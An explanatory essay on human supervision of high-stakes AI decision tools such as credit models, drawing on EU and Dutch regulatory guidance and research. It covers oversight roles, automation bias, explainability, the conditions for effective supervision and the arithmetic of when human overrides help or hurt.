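# Who should supervise high-stakes AI decisions, and what explanations they need

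## What does it mean for a person to supervise an AI decision?

Human supervision of AI, which most laws and research papers call human oversight, means assigning a person to watch an AI system or check its outputs, with the power to step in. Banks, employers, welfare agencies, hospitals and armed forces use AI to help make decisions that seriously affect other people, and legislators have often responded by requiring a person to take part. That requirement leaves open questions such as who the person is, what they can see, and what happens if they do nothing.

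*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight from a research seminar. Under this definition, oversight is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign someone to it and train them. That person monitors the system and intervenes when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a more demanding standard than having a human somewhere in the process.

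### A loan refusal and the people around it

Banks already make lending decisions this way. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of surveyed financial firms pilot or use AI for credit risk and underwriting. In business lending, AI tools may score the borrower and draft the loan memo before any banker sees the request, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Firms still rarely hand over the whole decision. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by British regulators in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive steps such as approving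 customer outcomes.

Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a software company. A customer applies for a loan, and the model estimates how likely the customer is to default and recommends refusal. A loan officer reads the recommendation and is allowed to overrule it. The customer changed jobs four months ago, for the same pay, and the model treats a short time in a job as a warning sign.

The software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The loan officer, who uses the model in lending, is the operator, and the customer is the affected person. The supervisor is whoever the bank assigns to check the model, with power to intervene. The bank can give this task to the loan officer or to somebody else, such as a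 risk manager who reads the refusals before the letters go out.

Gaube and colleagues separate these jobs into a task layer, where people and the AI system do the work, and an oversight layer, where people monitor that work. They point out that the labels describe roles rather than individuals. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, rejects one of its findings and reports the pattern to colleagues acts in both layers within a few minutes.

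A supervisor overrides the model by rejecting or changing its output. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes nearly the same loan case, in which a loan officer or risk manager has the final say, weighs exceptional circumstances such as a recent job change, and can also pause the model if they find systematic bias. In a real bank, different people would probably hold these two powers, because a branch loan officer is unlikely to have the authority to pause the model.

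*AI and Human Oversight* judges how high the stakes are by how strongly the AI's output shapes the decision and how bad the consequences of an error are, and it rates the loan case high on both. However, the consequences it lists (financial losses, regulatory penalties, damaged reputation, breaches of fair-lending rules) are mostly problems for the bank. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, starts with the effects on the individual. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) singles out decisions that have legal effects for individuals or otherwise affect them significantly, such as disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds, and recommends that more than one person check such decisions independently. It is better to start with the individual, because a customer can lose a house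 through a wrongful refusal that costs the bank almost nothing.

Some high-stakes decisions allow the supervisor much more time than others. A loan officer has hours or days, while someone supervising a driverless car may have a second or two, so the two decisions call for quite different arrangements.

### In the loop and on the loop

People usually describe human supervision of AI by the person's position relative to a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. People use these phrases loosely, so "in the loop" may describe either an annotator who labels training data or a manager who could in theory reverse a hiring recommendation.

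Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the spatial picture with the causal question of whether the process would produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and their involvement is constitutive. If the process produces a decision by default but the person can prevent or change it, they are on the loop and their involvement is corrective.

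The bank could require the officer to sign each refusal letter before it goes out, or it could send the letter at midnight unless the officer stops it. The screen may look identical, and the officer can overrule the model in both designs, but inattention has different effects. If the officer falls behind, the customer waits under the first design, while under the second the refusal goes out unchecked. Baum and Laux observe that an older and influential scale of automation puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps (the computer acts if the human approves; the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time). The scale treats the second as giving the machine slightly more authority, but in their view it changes the kind of causal role the human plays.

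Involvement on the loop also varies in timing. An officer who stops tonight's letter intervenes synchronously, before the decision takes effect. A manager who reads last month's refusals and has the model adjusted intervenes asynchronously, which may help future customers but comes too late for those already refused. Involvement can also be anticipatory, as when the bank rules in advance that the model may never refuse someone solely for a recent change of job, and revises the rule as it sees how the system behaves. If the bank holds a week's letters until somebody has reviewed the batch, the review is still synchronous despite the delay, because it can change the outcome for each applicant.

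The same distinction shows why a person can click "approve" on every case without supervising the decisions. If an officer signs two hundred refusals a day without reading them, no letter leaves the bank without the officer's click, but wrong recommendations get through as easily as right ones. For Baum and Laux, a person oversees a process only if they are systematically prepared to monitor it and in a position to intervene to substantially reduce its risks. They conclude that oversight is always a corrective role, even when the same person also holds a constitutive one.

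That conclusion is partly a matter of definition, and Baum and Laux present their taxonomy as a proposal, not as a reading of the AI Act. An officer who studies each file before signing does seem to be supervising the model, and on their scheme that officer fills two roles, one as a working part of the lending process and one as a check on it. Someone whose job is to keep loans moving has less distance from the process than an outsider would, so where the frontline person must do both, they suggest adding an independent reviewer elsewhere in the organisation.

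Public administration has real examples of staff approving automated decisions without properly reviewing them, even though they had formal authority to intervene. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check, under targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

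A supervisor who watches carefully and never intervenes may be doing the job well, because they would have stepped in if the AI had produced a bad output. You therefore can't distinguish a careful supervisor of a good model from an inattentive supervisor of a bad one by counting overrides. The EDPS suggests planting simulated errors to see who notices, provided the test harms nobody.

### Automation bias

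Even a supervisor with time and authority may accept a system's output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on advice that is wrong. The loan officer commits an error of omission by missing a forged payslip because the model did not flag it, and an error of commission by refusing a sound applicant because the model recommended it. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name and, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, requires providers to enable awareness of it.

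In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine relied on paid online workers who had reason to hurry and who judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The other four all tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that resembled their own work. Some laboratory results therefore probably exaggerate how much automation bias would affect a loan officer reviewing a real file, though the radiologist experiment shows that professional knowledge does not always prevent it.

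Supervisors can also lose independence more subtly, through long use of the system. Baum and Laux ask whether the human could have formed the same judgement without the system. A new loan officer who reads the file before looking at the score probably could. An officer who has used the model for ten years may have come to see risk much as the model scores it, and may then struggle to spot its mistakes even when looking for them.

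Whether a supervisor agrees with the model is not enough to show whether they are biased or have good judgement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who receives a warning whenever the model is unsure of its prediction. The lender may rescue an applicant whose circumstances the data represent poorly, but may also refuse someone the model would have accepted. If such refusals track race or sex, the lender's review makes discrimination worse. More generally, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 loan recommendations wrong. A loan officer corrects 40 of these, but also overrides 50 of the 900 that were right. The bank ends with 110 wrong decisions, ten more than if it had followed every recommendation. Supervision improves decisions only when the corrections outnumber the wrong overrides, or at least prevent more harm than those overrides cause.

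### Models people can follow and models explained afterwards

The officer needs some idea of the reasons behind a recommendation to tell whether it is good or bad. Explainability is the degree to which someone can give reasons for a system's outputs in a form that a particular audience can use. There are two broad ways to achieve explainability.

The bank can use a model simple enough to follow. Suppose it scores applicants like this:

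score = 300 + 4 × (full years in current job) + 2 × (income in thousands) − 60 × (missed payments)

and recommends refusal below 400. The customer earns 40,000, has missed no payments and has just started a new job, so the score is 380. Six years into the old job, on the same pay, it would have been 404. The officer can see that the job change alone turned an acceptance into a refusal, and can ask whether it deserves that weight. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such systems "glassbox" models, with linear regression and decision trees among its examples. Their explanations lose nothing, because the explanation is the model.

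The alternative is an opaque model, such as a large neural network, plus a separate procedure that explains its outputs afterwards ("post hoc"). One common procedure feeds the opaque model many slightly altered copies of the application, records the answers, and fits a simple formula, called a surrogate, that reproduces them as closely as possible. The officer then reads the formula. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) warns that the result only approximates the original model's logic and can misrepresent it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects more strongly that such accounts approximate what a system outputs and do not show how it reasons. If the opaque model relied on the customer's postcode, and postcodes correlate with income, the surrogate might credit income, and the officer would check payslips even though the model had relied on the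 postcode.

The standard reason for choosing an opaque model is accuracy. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) says most research concentrates on post-hoc methods because opaque models often outperform interpretable ones. But the insurance paper cites a comparison of models for predicting reoffending in which the interpretable ones did just as well. Whether an interpretable model is less accurate seems to depend on the problem, and a bank would have to test this on its own data before using accuracy to justify an opaque model.

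Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, for example that each year in a job adds four points. A local explanation accounts for one output, for example that this customer lost 24 points by changing jobs. With the simple formula, the same line provides both. With an opaque model, they usually require different techniques, and an explanation that fits one refusal may be little help in understanding the next. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches scope to audience. Developers and auditors mostly need global explanations, while operators and affected persons need local ones.

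People looking at the same refusal may need different things from its explanation. The loan officer, who knows lending but perhaps little about machine learning, wants to know whether to trust the recommendation. The customer wants to know what to contest, or what to change before applying again. An engineer at the software company may only want to know whether a data field has broken. Dhar and colleagues write that "explanations are always for someone, about something". *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of explanation, adds that neither a transparent model nor a plausible account after the fact automatically meets the recipient's need. A rule that only requires the bank to make its model explainable is incomplete, because the bank can't tell what to produce until it knows who will use the explanation and for what.

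## What must a supervisor know and be able to do?

A good explanation is of little use to a loan officer who has little time to consider it and no authority to change the outcome. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of supervision to be reducing risk. On that basis, they set out four conditions that a supervisor must meet to be effective, and argue that meeting all four is enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

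### The four conditions

Supervisors have causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power they need depends on the system. Someone watching a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. The condition fails if the stop button is broken or the organisation routinely ignores the supervisor's objections. For example, a loan officer whose manager reverses every override has no causal power, even if the job description grants the authority to override. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options".

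Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation the supervisor has to decide about. This means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. The supervisor can be unsure about a lot, as long as they know enough to do the job. A system's output can distort this knowledge. For example, a judge who sees a high reoffending score before reading the file may then notice mainly the facts that fit it.

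Self-control means that the supervisor can choose any of the available actions and then carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can undermine self-control, as can the job itself. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, supervision fails even though nobody has been careless. A very fast reaction can still be self-controlled. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures someone.

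Supervisors must have fitting intentions, which means they want to reduce risks while giving due weight to the interests of users and other people. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Good people can also fail this condition if their employer gives them conflicting duties. For example, a human resources manager may have to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, but correcting an unfair ranking may require inviting people who look weaker on paper.

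In their view, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control over a risk is morally responsible for dealing with it. An effective supervisor is therefore someone who has both this responsibility and fitting intentions. The racist reviewer is fully responsible for the harm, but he is useless as a safeguard because he lacks fitting intentions. Under this account, a bank also can't make a loan officer responsible for the model's mistakes just by calling them a supervisor. If the bank's managers could also have prevented a mistake, they share the responsibility.

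However, this account of responsibility excuses some supervisors whom most people would blame. A loan officer who skips the training on the model lacks epistemic access, so by the definition they aren't responsible for errors that the training would have helped them catch. The natural fix is to hold the officer responsible for the earlier decision to skip the training, but then an organisation has to examine how its supervisors came to be ignorant as well as what they knew when the error occurred.

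Competence is not listed as a separate condition because being competent at a task roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover. A competent person is more likely to meet them, and Sterz and colleagues doubt that an incompetent one could.

### Are the conditions sufficient?

The answer depends on how strictly we read "sufficient knowledge". Sterz and colleagues say that a supervisor has enough epistemic access if they know enough to achieve their objectives. On this reading, the four conditions nearly guarantee success by definition, because whenever a willing, powerful and alert supervisor fails, we can conclude that they didn't know enough. This is coherent, but it doesn't help a bank choose a supervisor before anything has gone wrong.

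The bank can only check things like authority, training, working hours and conflicts of interest, and conditions limited to these are not sufficient. A loan officer could pass every check, read each file carefully and still be wrong about which refusals are mistaken, because files often don't contain enough information to tell a sound borrower from a risky one. An officer who sincerely wants to protect customers might even do worse than a lazy colleague, by overriding more refusals.

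Some harms are also visible only across many cases. Suppose the model refuses slightly more women than men with similar finances. Each refusal looks defensible, so reviewing individual files won't reveal the pattern. Somebody has to look at the totals, which usually means adding another layer of supervision.

Sterz and colleagues say their conditions are deliberately vague because a robot and an admissions tool require different things. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. The conditions are therefore better for ruling supervisors out than for approving them. If one is clearly missing, the organisation knows that supervision will fail and roughly what to fix, but it still has to measure whether supervision works when all four seem to be present.

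### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Gaube and colleagues break the conditions down into things an organisation can check more easily. They connect epistemic access with monitoring and causal power with intervention, and give preconditions for each. One of their examples is a system that scores recorded job interviews. One part of the software transcribes the applicant's answers, and another, developed from the answers of 1,000 earlier applicants, scores the applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100 percent. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to interview in person, but is free to ignore them.

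To monitor this system, the manager first needs access to the relevant information. In the case Gaube and colleagues describe, a warning tool tracks sound quality and the rate of transcription errors. If the screen showed only the fit score, even a conscientious manager would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The manager must then notice the information. A small grey warning beside one name in a list of three hundred is available, but a tired person is likely to miss it. Finally, the manager must interpret it correctly. Someone who sees "high transcription error rate" might conclude that the applicant speaks badly, when it actually means that the score is unreliable.

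The right remedy depends on which of these steps has failed, and the remedies can work against each other. Training doesn't help people see information that the system never displays, but adding information to the screen may make the important part harder to spot.

Gaube and colleagues assess intervention by asking whether the supervisor is capable of acting and whether the action is feasible. Capability includes permission, skill, willingness, an accurate picture of the situation and coordination with colleagues. When the team wrote out the roles in the hiring case, they noticed that two people were formally in charge of supervision and that each might leave the problem to the other.

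Whether a supervisor can feasibly intervene depends on effort, cost, urgency and the risks of the intervention itself. A hiring manager can ignore a doubtful score and watch the applicant's video instead, but can't do that for eight hundred applicants in a week. If air traffic controllers distrust the software that predicts collisions, they can switch to their own judgement, but they are more constrained than the hiring manager because the aircraft keep flying while they think.

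### Knowledge of the field, the system and the case

Supervisors need several kinds of knowledge, and an expert in one may lack another. The hiring manager needs to know the field (what makes a person good at this job), the system (how the software produces a score and when it goes wrong) and the individual case (what this applicant said, and under what conditions).

Suppose an applicant with a cheap microphone and a strong accent gives an excellent answer and scores 35 percent. A manager who knows hiring but not the software will assume the score reflects the quality of the answer. A technician who knows the software will distrust the score, but may not be able to judge the answer even after listening to the recording. Someone who understands both hiring and the software but never opens the recording will know that such failures happen, but can't tell that one happened here.

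The Dutch data protection authority has published guidance on all of these. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), came out in March 2025, and the final version followed in July. The guidance concerns people who review an algorithm's output before a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a decision with a human step still counts as solely automated unless that step is meaningful.

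The authority wants reviewers to have the skills to make the decision and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. Without that understanding, it says, a reviewer would have to redo the whole assessment to judge the output. It suggests testing reviewers with specific questions, such as which inputs matter most, how the output changes if one of them changes, which groups the algorithm flags more often, and how often it makes mistakes. The loan officer would pass such a test by knowing how heavily the model weighs a recent change of job.

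The draft gives simple, realistic examples of how knowledge of the case helps a reviewer. An algorithm flags an unusually large sum as possible fraud, but a person sees that somebody misplaced a comma. An address field is empty because the person has a protected address. A warehouse worker looks like a poor performer because they clocked in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. Nobody needs technical training to catch these errors, but the reviewer must have access to more information than the algorithm used, and must sometimes be able to contact the person concerned. The authority adds that people may experience a request for more information as a burden or an accusation.

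Few people will know both the software and a specialised field such as medicine well. For such fields, the authority proposes a "team-in-the-loop", in which those who decide about people work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. Together they could have all the knowledge needed, but only if they discuss actual cases. A technician who knows about the sound problem and a manager who has watched the video can still reject a good applicant if neither tells the other what they know.

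Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of consultation replies, reports that some respondents thought meaningful intervention impossible, however competent the supervisor, when nobody can explain the data and the algorithm in an understandable way, as with machine learning that searches for complex patterns. The authority is more cautious in its own draft, which says that techniques under development may give enough insight. The respondents' claim seems too strong as a general rule, since a radiologist can check an opaque program's finding by looking at the scan. It is more convincing for predictions such as loan default, where the officer has no similar way to check whether the model is right.

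### Discretion, authority and time

The authority uses the term discretion, or "menselijk inzicht" (human insight) in the Dutch text, for what humans specifically contribute. It includes empathy, experience, moral judgement and the ability to make an exception, and the authority admits that it is hard to define. Discretion is also hard to defend against a numerical score. In one of the draft's examples, an interviewer concludes from experience that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm scored the candidate 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. The interviewer can't account for their impression with the same precision and may start to doubt it. However, the impression might be a prejudice, and the authority acknowledges that removing human bias is sometimes a good reason to use an algorithm. Discretion doesn't improve decisions by itself, so an organisation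 has to find out whether its reviewers' exceptions are good ones.

Supervisors must be able to use the authority they formally have. The draft describes a manager who gets an automated email about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person. The manager was never told how to change anything in the system, so the mistake remains. In the Polish employment offices, advisers rarely overrode the algorithm that sorted job seekers. The staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves.

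An organisation has to check the quality of its reviewers' work, so it can reasonably record overrides, but requiring explanations only for disagreement is a problem. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make supervisors more attentive, but that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand. One remedy would be to ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances too, so that reviewers could not count on avoiding paperwork by agreeing with the system.

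The authority sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. As a cautionary example, it cites a study of content moderators at a large social network who had a few seconds for each item that an algorithm had flagged, and whose presence mainly gave the impression of human control when there was little.

The point at which a person enters the process also matters. An algorithm may label a pupil a "slacker" and leave a teacher to confirm or reject the label, or it may supply several pieces of information from which the teacher draws a conclusion. The authority considers intervention less meaningful if a person only checks a finished output, especially one whose origin is unclear, although a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful. Some respondents wanted to stop algorithms from giving reviewers a finished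 decision at all.

A less drastic option is to have reviewers form their own view of the file before they see the output, so that it doesn't influence their first reading. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide partly counters the effect of seeing a score, but also makes them like the system less. This approach takes longer too, so unless the organisation reduces the number of cases, reviewers may give each one less attention, offsetting the gain in independence.

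Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the final guidance in July 2025, under the same four headings as the draft (people, technology and design, process, and governance). A few weeks later the authority applied the guidance to the Dutch tax administration, which uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for closer attention. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation attached to a letter of August 2025, it wrote that intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. It wrote that employees must have access to all relevant information, be able to weigh individual circumstances, understand broadly how the tool selects cases, and be able and willing to go against it. If time pressure or an unclear system gets in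 their way, the decision may still count as solely automated.

The tax administration reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15 percent, and it didn't know about the rest. The authority told the administration to examine whether the reported intervention was meaningful. A large organisation can evidently know that people are involved in its decisions without knowing whether they affect the outcome.

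Respondents to the consultation also warned that organisations may blame individual reviewers for errors caused by broader choices, and that the reviewers' involvement can make a bad system look legitimate. Sterz and colleagues' formula supports the concern about blame, since under it a reviewer who lacked the time or information to catch an error was not morally responsible for catching it.

### When supervision adds more errors than it removes

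A supervisor can meet every requirement so far and still make decisions worse, as in the earlier loan example, where wrong overrides outnumbered corrections. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection. A radar operator, for example, has to decide whether a faint mark is an aircraft or noise, and one who never wants to miss an aircraft will raise many false alarms. Supervisors face the same trade-off between missing AI errors and overriding correct decisions, and simple arithmetic shows how severe it is.

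Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those wrong outputs that the supervisor corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrides. Suppose each output is a plain yes or no, so that overriding a wrong output always makes it right and overriding a right one always makes it wrong. If both kinds of error cost the same, supervision reduces errors only if

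e·h > (1 − e)·f

Now suppose the 1,000 loan recommendations come from a better model that gets only 5% of them wrong. The loan officer corrects 60% of the wrong ones (30 of 50) but wrongly overrides 10% of the right ones (95 of 950), so the number of errors rises from 50 to 115. To break even, the officer could wrongly override only 30 of the 950 right recommendations, or about 3.2%.

The officer does badly because right recommendations are much more common than wrong ones. Rearranging the formula gives h/f > (1 − e)/e. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the supervisor must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The threshold falls to 4 times if 20% are wrong and rises to 99 times if 1% are wrong. The officer in the example is 6 times as likely to override a wrong output, and so would improve any model that is wrong more than about 14% of the time. If a bank buys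 a better model and keeps the same reviewers, they may therefore start making decisions worse, even if they improved them before.

The officer could respond by overriding less often. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and their readiness to act on a suspicion. In its standard form, each case produces some degree of suspicion, which follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width, centred higher, for wrong ones. The supervisor overrides whenever suspicion passes a chosen threshold. The distance between the centres, called d′, measures ability and is about 1.5 standard deviations for the loan officer. The table shows what an officer with that ability achieves at different thresholds. The last column counts leaving a wrong recommendation in place as 19 times as harmful as overriding a right one.

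| How readily the officer overrides | Wrong outputs corrected (of 50) | Right outputs spoiled (of 950) | Errors at the end | Harm at 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 50 | 950 |
| Very reluctantly | 6 | 3 | 47 | 839 |
| As in the example | 30 | 95 | 115 | 475 |
| Very readily | 39 | 210 | 221 | 419 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the very reluctant officer has found the best threshold for stepping in, but prevents only three errors in a thousand. Better judgement about when to step in can't achieve much more than that. To prevent many more errors, the officer would need to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, through more knowledge or better information.

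The result changes completely when the two kinds of error do unequal harm. If leaving a wrong output in place does 19 times as much harm as a wrong override, the officer who overrides very readily is the best of the four, even though the number of errors more than quadruples. In general, supervision reduces harm if e·h·M > (1 − e)·f·O, where M is the harm done by a wrong output left in place and O is the harm done by a wrong override. With the loan officer's original figures, M has to be at least 3.2 times O. The difference could easily be that large when a doctor checks scans that a program has cleared of bleeding in the brain, because a missed bleed may kill the patient, while a false alarm may only lead to another examination.

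For loans, whether the officer's overrides do more good than harm depends on whose losses count. Suppose the bank sends the officer only refusals, so all 1,000 recommendations are refusals, and the officer overrides some of them, lending to 30 customers who will repay and 95 who won't. If the bank forgoes 2,000 in profit on each sound customer it refuses and loses 10,000 on each bad loan, the overrides gain it 60,000 and lose it 950,000, so it has reason to discourage them. But if each of the 30 sound customers would otherwise have lost a house, and that loss is counted at 40,000, the gain rises to 1,260,000 and exceeds the loss. A complete account would also include the harm that default does to the 95 borrowers, which could reverse the result again. If the officer reviews approvals as well, some wrong overrides will produce wrongful refusals, and the bank has to calculate the gains and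 losses separately for each kind of recommendation.

Organisations can also improve the balance by choosing which outputs people review. Sterz and colleagues list this preselection among the technical aids to supervision. Suppose the bank picks out 100 doubtful recommendations that contain 30 of the 50 wrong ones. If the officer is as accurate as before, they correct 18 wrong recommendations and change 7 correct ones to wrong, so the total falls from 50 errors to 39. That total includes the 20 wrong recommendations that go through without review. Doubtful cases may also be harder to judge, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

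All of this requires figures for e, h and f, which few organisations will have. The final Dutch guidance calls for monitoring measures such as how often reviewers override, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). But only 30 of the loan officer's 125 overrides are correct, even though the override rate of 12.5% might look like healthy independence. The bank also can't learn much by waiting, because it never finds out whether the customers it refused would have repaid.

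The planted-error test suggested by the EDPS, which the Dutch draft calls mystery shopping, is more useful because it estimates h. To estimate f, the organisation also has to include many outputs it already knows are right. With only 30, an officer who wrongly overrides 10% of right outputs has nearly a one in five chance of making at most one such mistake. The officer would then look safe while more than doubling the bank's errors.

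## Which person or body should hold the role?

A bank can learn whether its supervisor makes decisions more accurate by counting corrections and wrong overrides. But organisations also involve people for other reasons, such as giving a refused customer somebody to argue with, and a supervisor who suits one purpose may be useless for another. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify nine purposes that lawmakers may have when they add a person to an automated decision. They leave open who that person should be, but argue that the purpose determines what the person must be able to do, which makes it easier to ask who could do it.

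### From purpose to person

Correcting errors is the most obvious purpose. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for benefit fraud. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check, then began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't answer. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. Review may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and nearly half of the reviewed accusations were still wrong. To correct errors, an agency needs an investigator who can open the claim, call the employer and drop the charge.

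The right person also depends on the kind of error. An investigator can catch a wrong fact, but some outputs are right for most people and wrong for a particular person. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the hospital can give a blood transfusion, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. The treating doctor would probably know this, unlike a more eminent specialist in another city. Bias may show only in the totals, as in the earlier example of women refused loans, so finding it requires someone with figures for each group. Deciding whether a difference is unfair requires someone with the authority to make that judgement for the organisation.

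A person may also be there to take over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot sends the aircraft into a dive. This resilience role requires someone who is present and whose skills are current, but who doesn't have to review routine outputs. At the bank, staff who still know how to assess a loan by hand could fill this role.

A supervisor whose job is to justify decisions needs insight into the system's output but, as Crootof and colleagues point out, doesn't need the power to change it. They cite work by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the origin of the data mattered far more. A human spokesperson might therefore make a decision more acceptable without making it better. A friendly loan officer, for example, can give plausible reasons that have nothing to do with how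 the model produced its output. To justify a decision honestly, the supervisor has to know the real grounds for it, which usually means having taken part in the decision or having a reliable explanation of the output.

Some people think that automated decisions about important matters offend human dignity because they reduce a person to their data. In the strong version of this argument, human involvement is respectful in itself, so the reviewer could be anyone, even someone who knew nothing about lending. In the weaker version, the reviewer has to do something for the affected person, such as consider their circumstances or let them contest the result. The weaker version is more plausible, because an officer who confirms a refusal in three seconds shows the customer little respect. Under that version, the reviewer should be someone who will listen to the customer, can change the outcome,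 and preferably had no part in the original refusal.

A person can fairly be held accountable for an outcome only if they had the power and knowledge to prevent it. Organisations are tempted to pick the nearest person instead. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the helmsmen missed the notice showing which station controlled the steering because the type was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

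The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in the captain's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that failures are often outside the human's control and that the law should avoid scapegoating people. For the credit model, the accountable person should probably be the manager who approved it and set the officers' workload.

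The other purposes have less to do with good decisions. A person may be there to slow a system down, help the public use it, preserve a job, or show that the organisation has done something. Professionals who want to protect their jobs can easily claim they are needed to correct errors. Sometimes they are, but then the organisation should be able to measure the errors they correct and compare that benefit with what it would gain from a better system.

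These purposes can conflict. A judge who predicts reoffending less accurately than a program might still be the right person to pass sentence, because defendants should get a hearing and reasons. The same loss of accuracy would be hard to defend in predicting which sewers need repair. Crootof and colleagues read the draft AI Act as mixing correction with dignity, because its supervision rule aimed to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A deployer therefore has to decide for each system what it wants the supervisor to achieve.

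### Comparing the candidates

Suppose the bank has to appoint someone to supervise its credit model. The table sets out how seven candidates would probably compare.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Authority | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (the operator) | Lending and the applicant; little about the model | Low: works to the lending targets and sees the score | Can change one decision | Low, since the officer already reads the file |
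| Senior credit specialist | Difficult lending cases | Moderate: outranks the officer but shares the department's habits | Can overrule officers and change lending practice | High per case |
| Second reviewer from another team | Lending, but only what is in the file | Good if they read the file before seeing the score | Depends on the rule for disagreements | Up to twice the review time |
| Technical staff | The model and the totals; little about applicants | Moderate: may have chosen or adjusted the model | Can pause or correct the model if managers allow it | Moderate, spread over many cases |
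| Compliance officer or committee | The law, complaints and audit reports | Good if they report to someone outside lending | Can stop the bank using the model | Low per case, but slow |
| The provider's staff | The model's design and known faults | Low: their employer sells the model | Can change the model but not a loan decision | Partly hidden in the contract |
| Outside or lay body | Public expectations and the views of affected people | Best, unless the bank chooses and pays its members | Usually limited to appeals or advice | High to set up and slow |

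No candidate does well on every criterion. People close to the decision know the most about the individual case, but they share the department's targets and way of thinking. Crootof and colleagues doubt that people deeply embedded in an organisation's culture will change the outcomes the organisation prefers. Outsiders can object more freely but depend on insiders for the facts.

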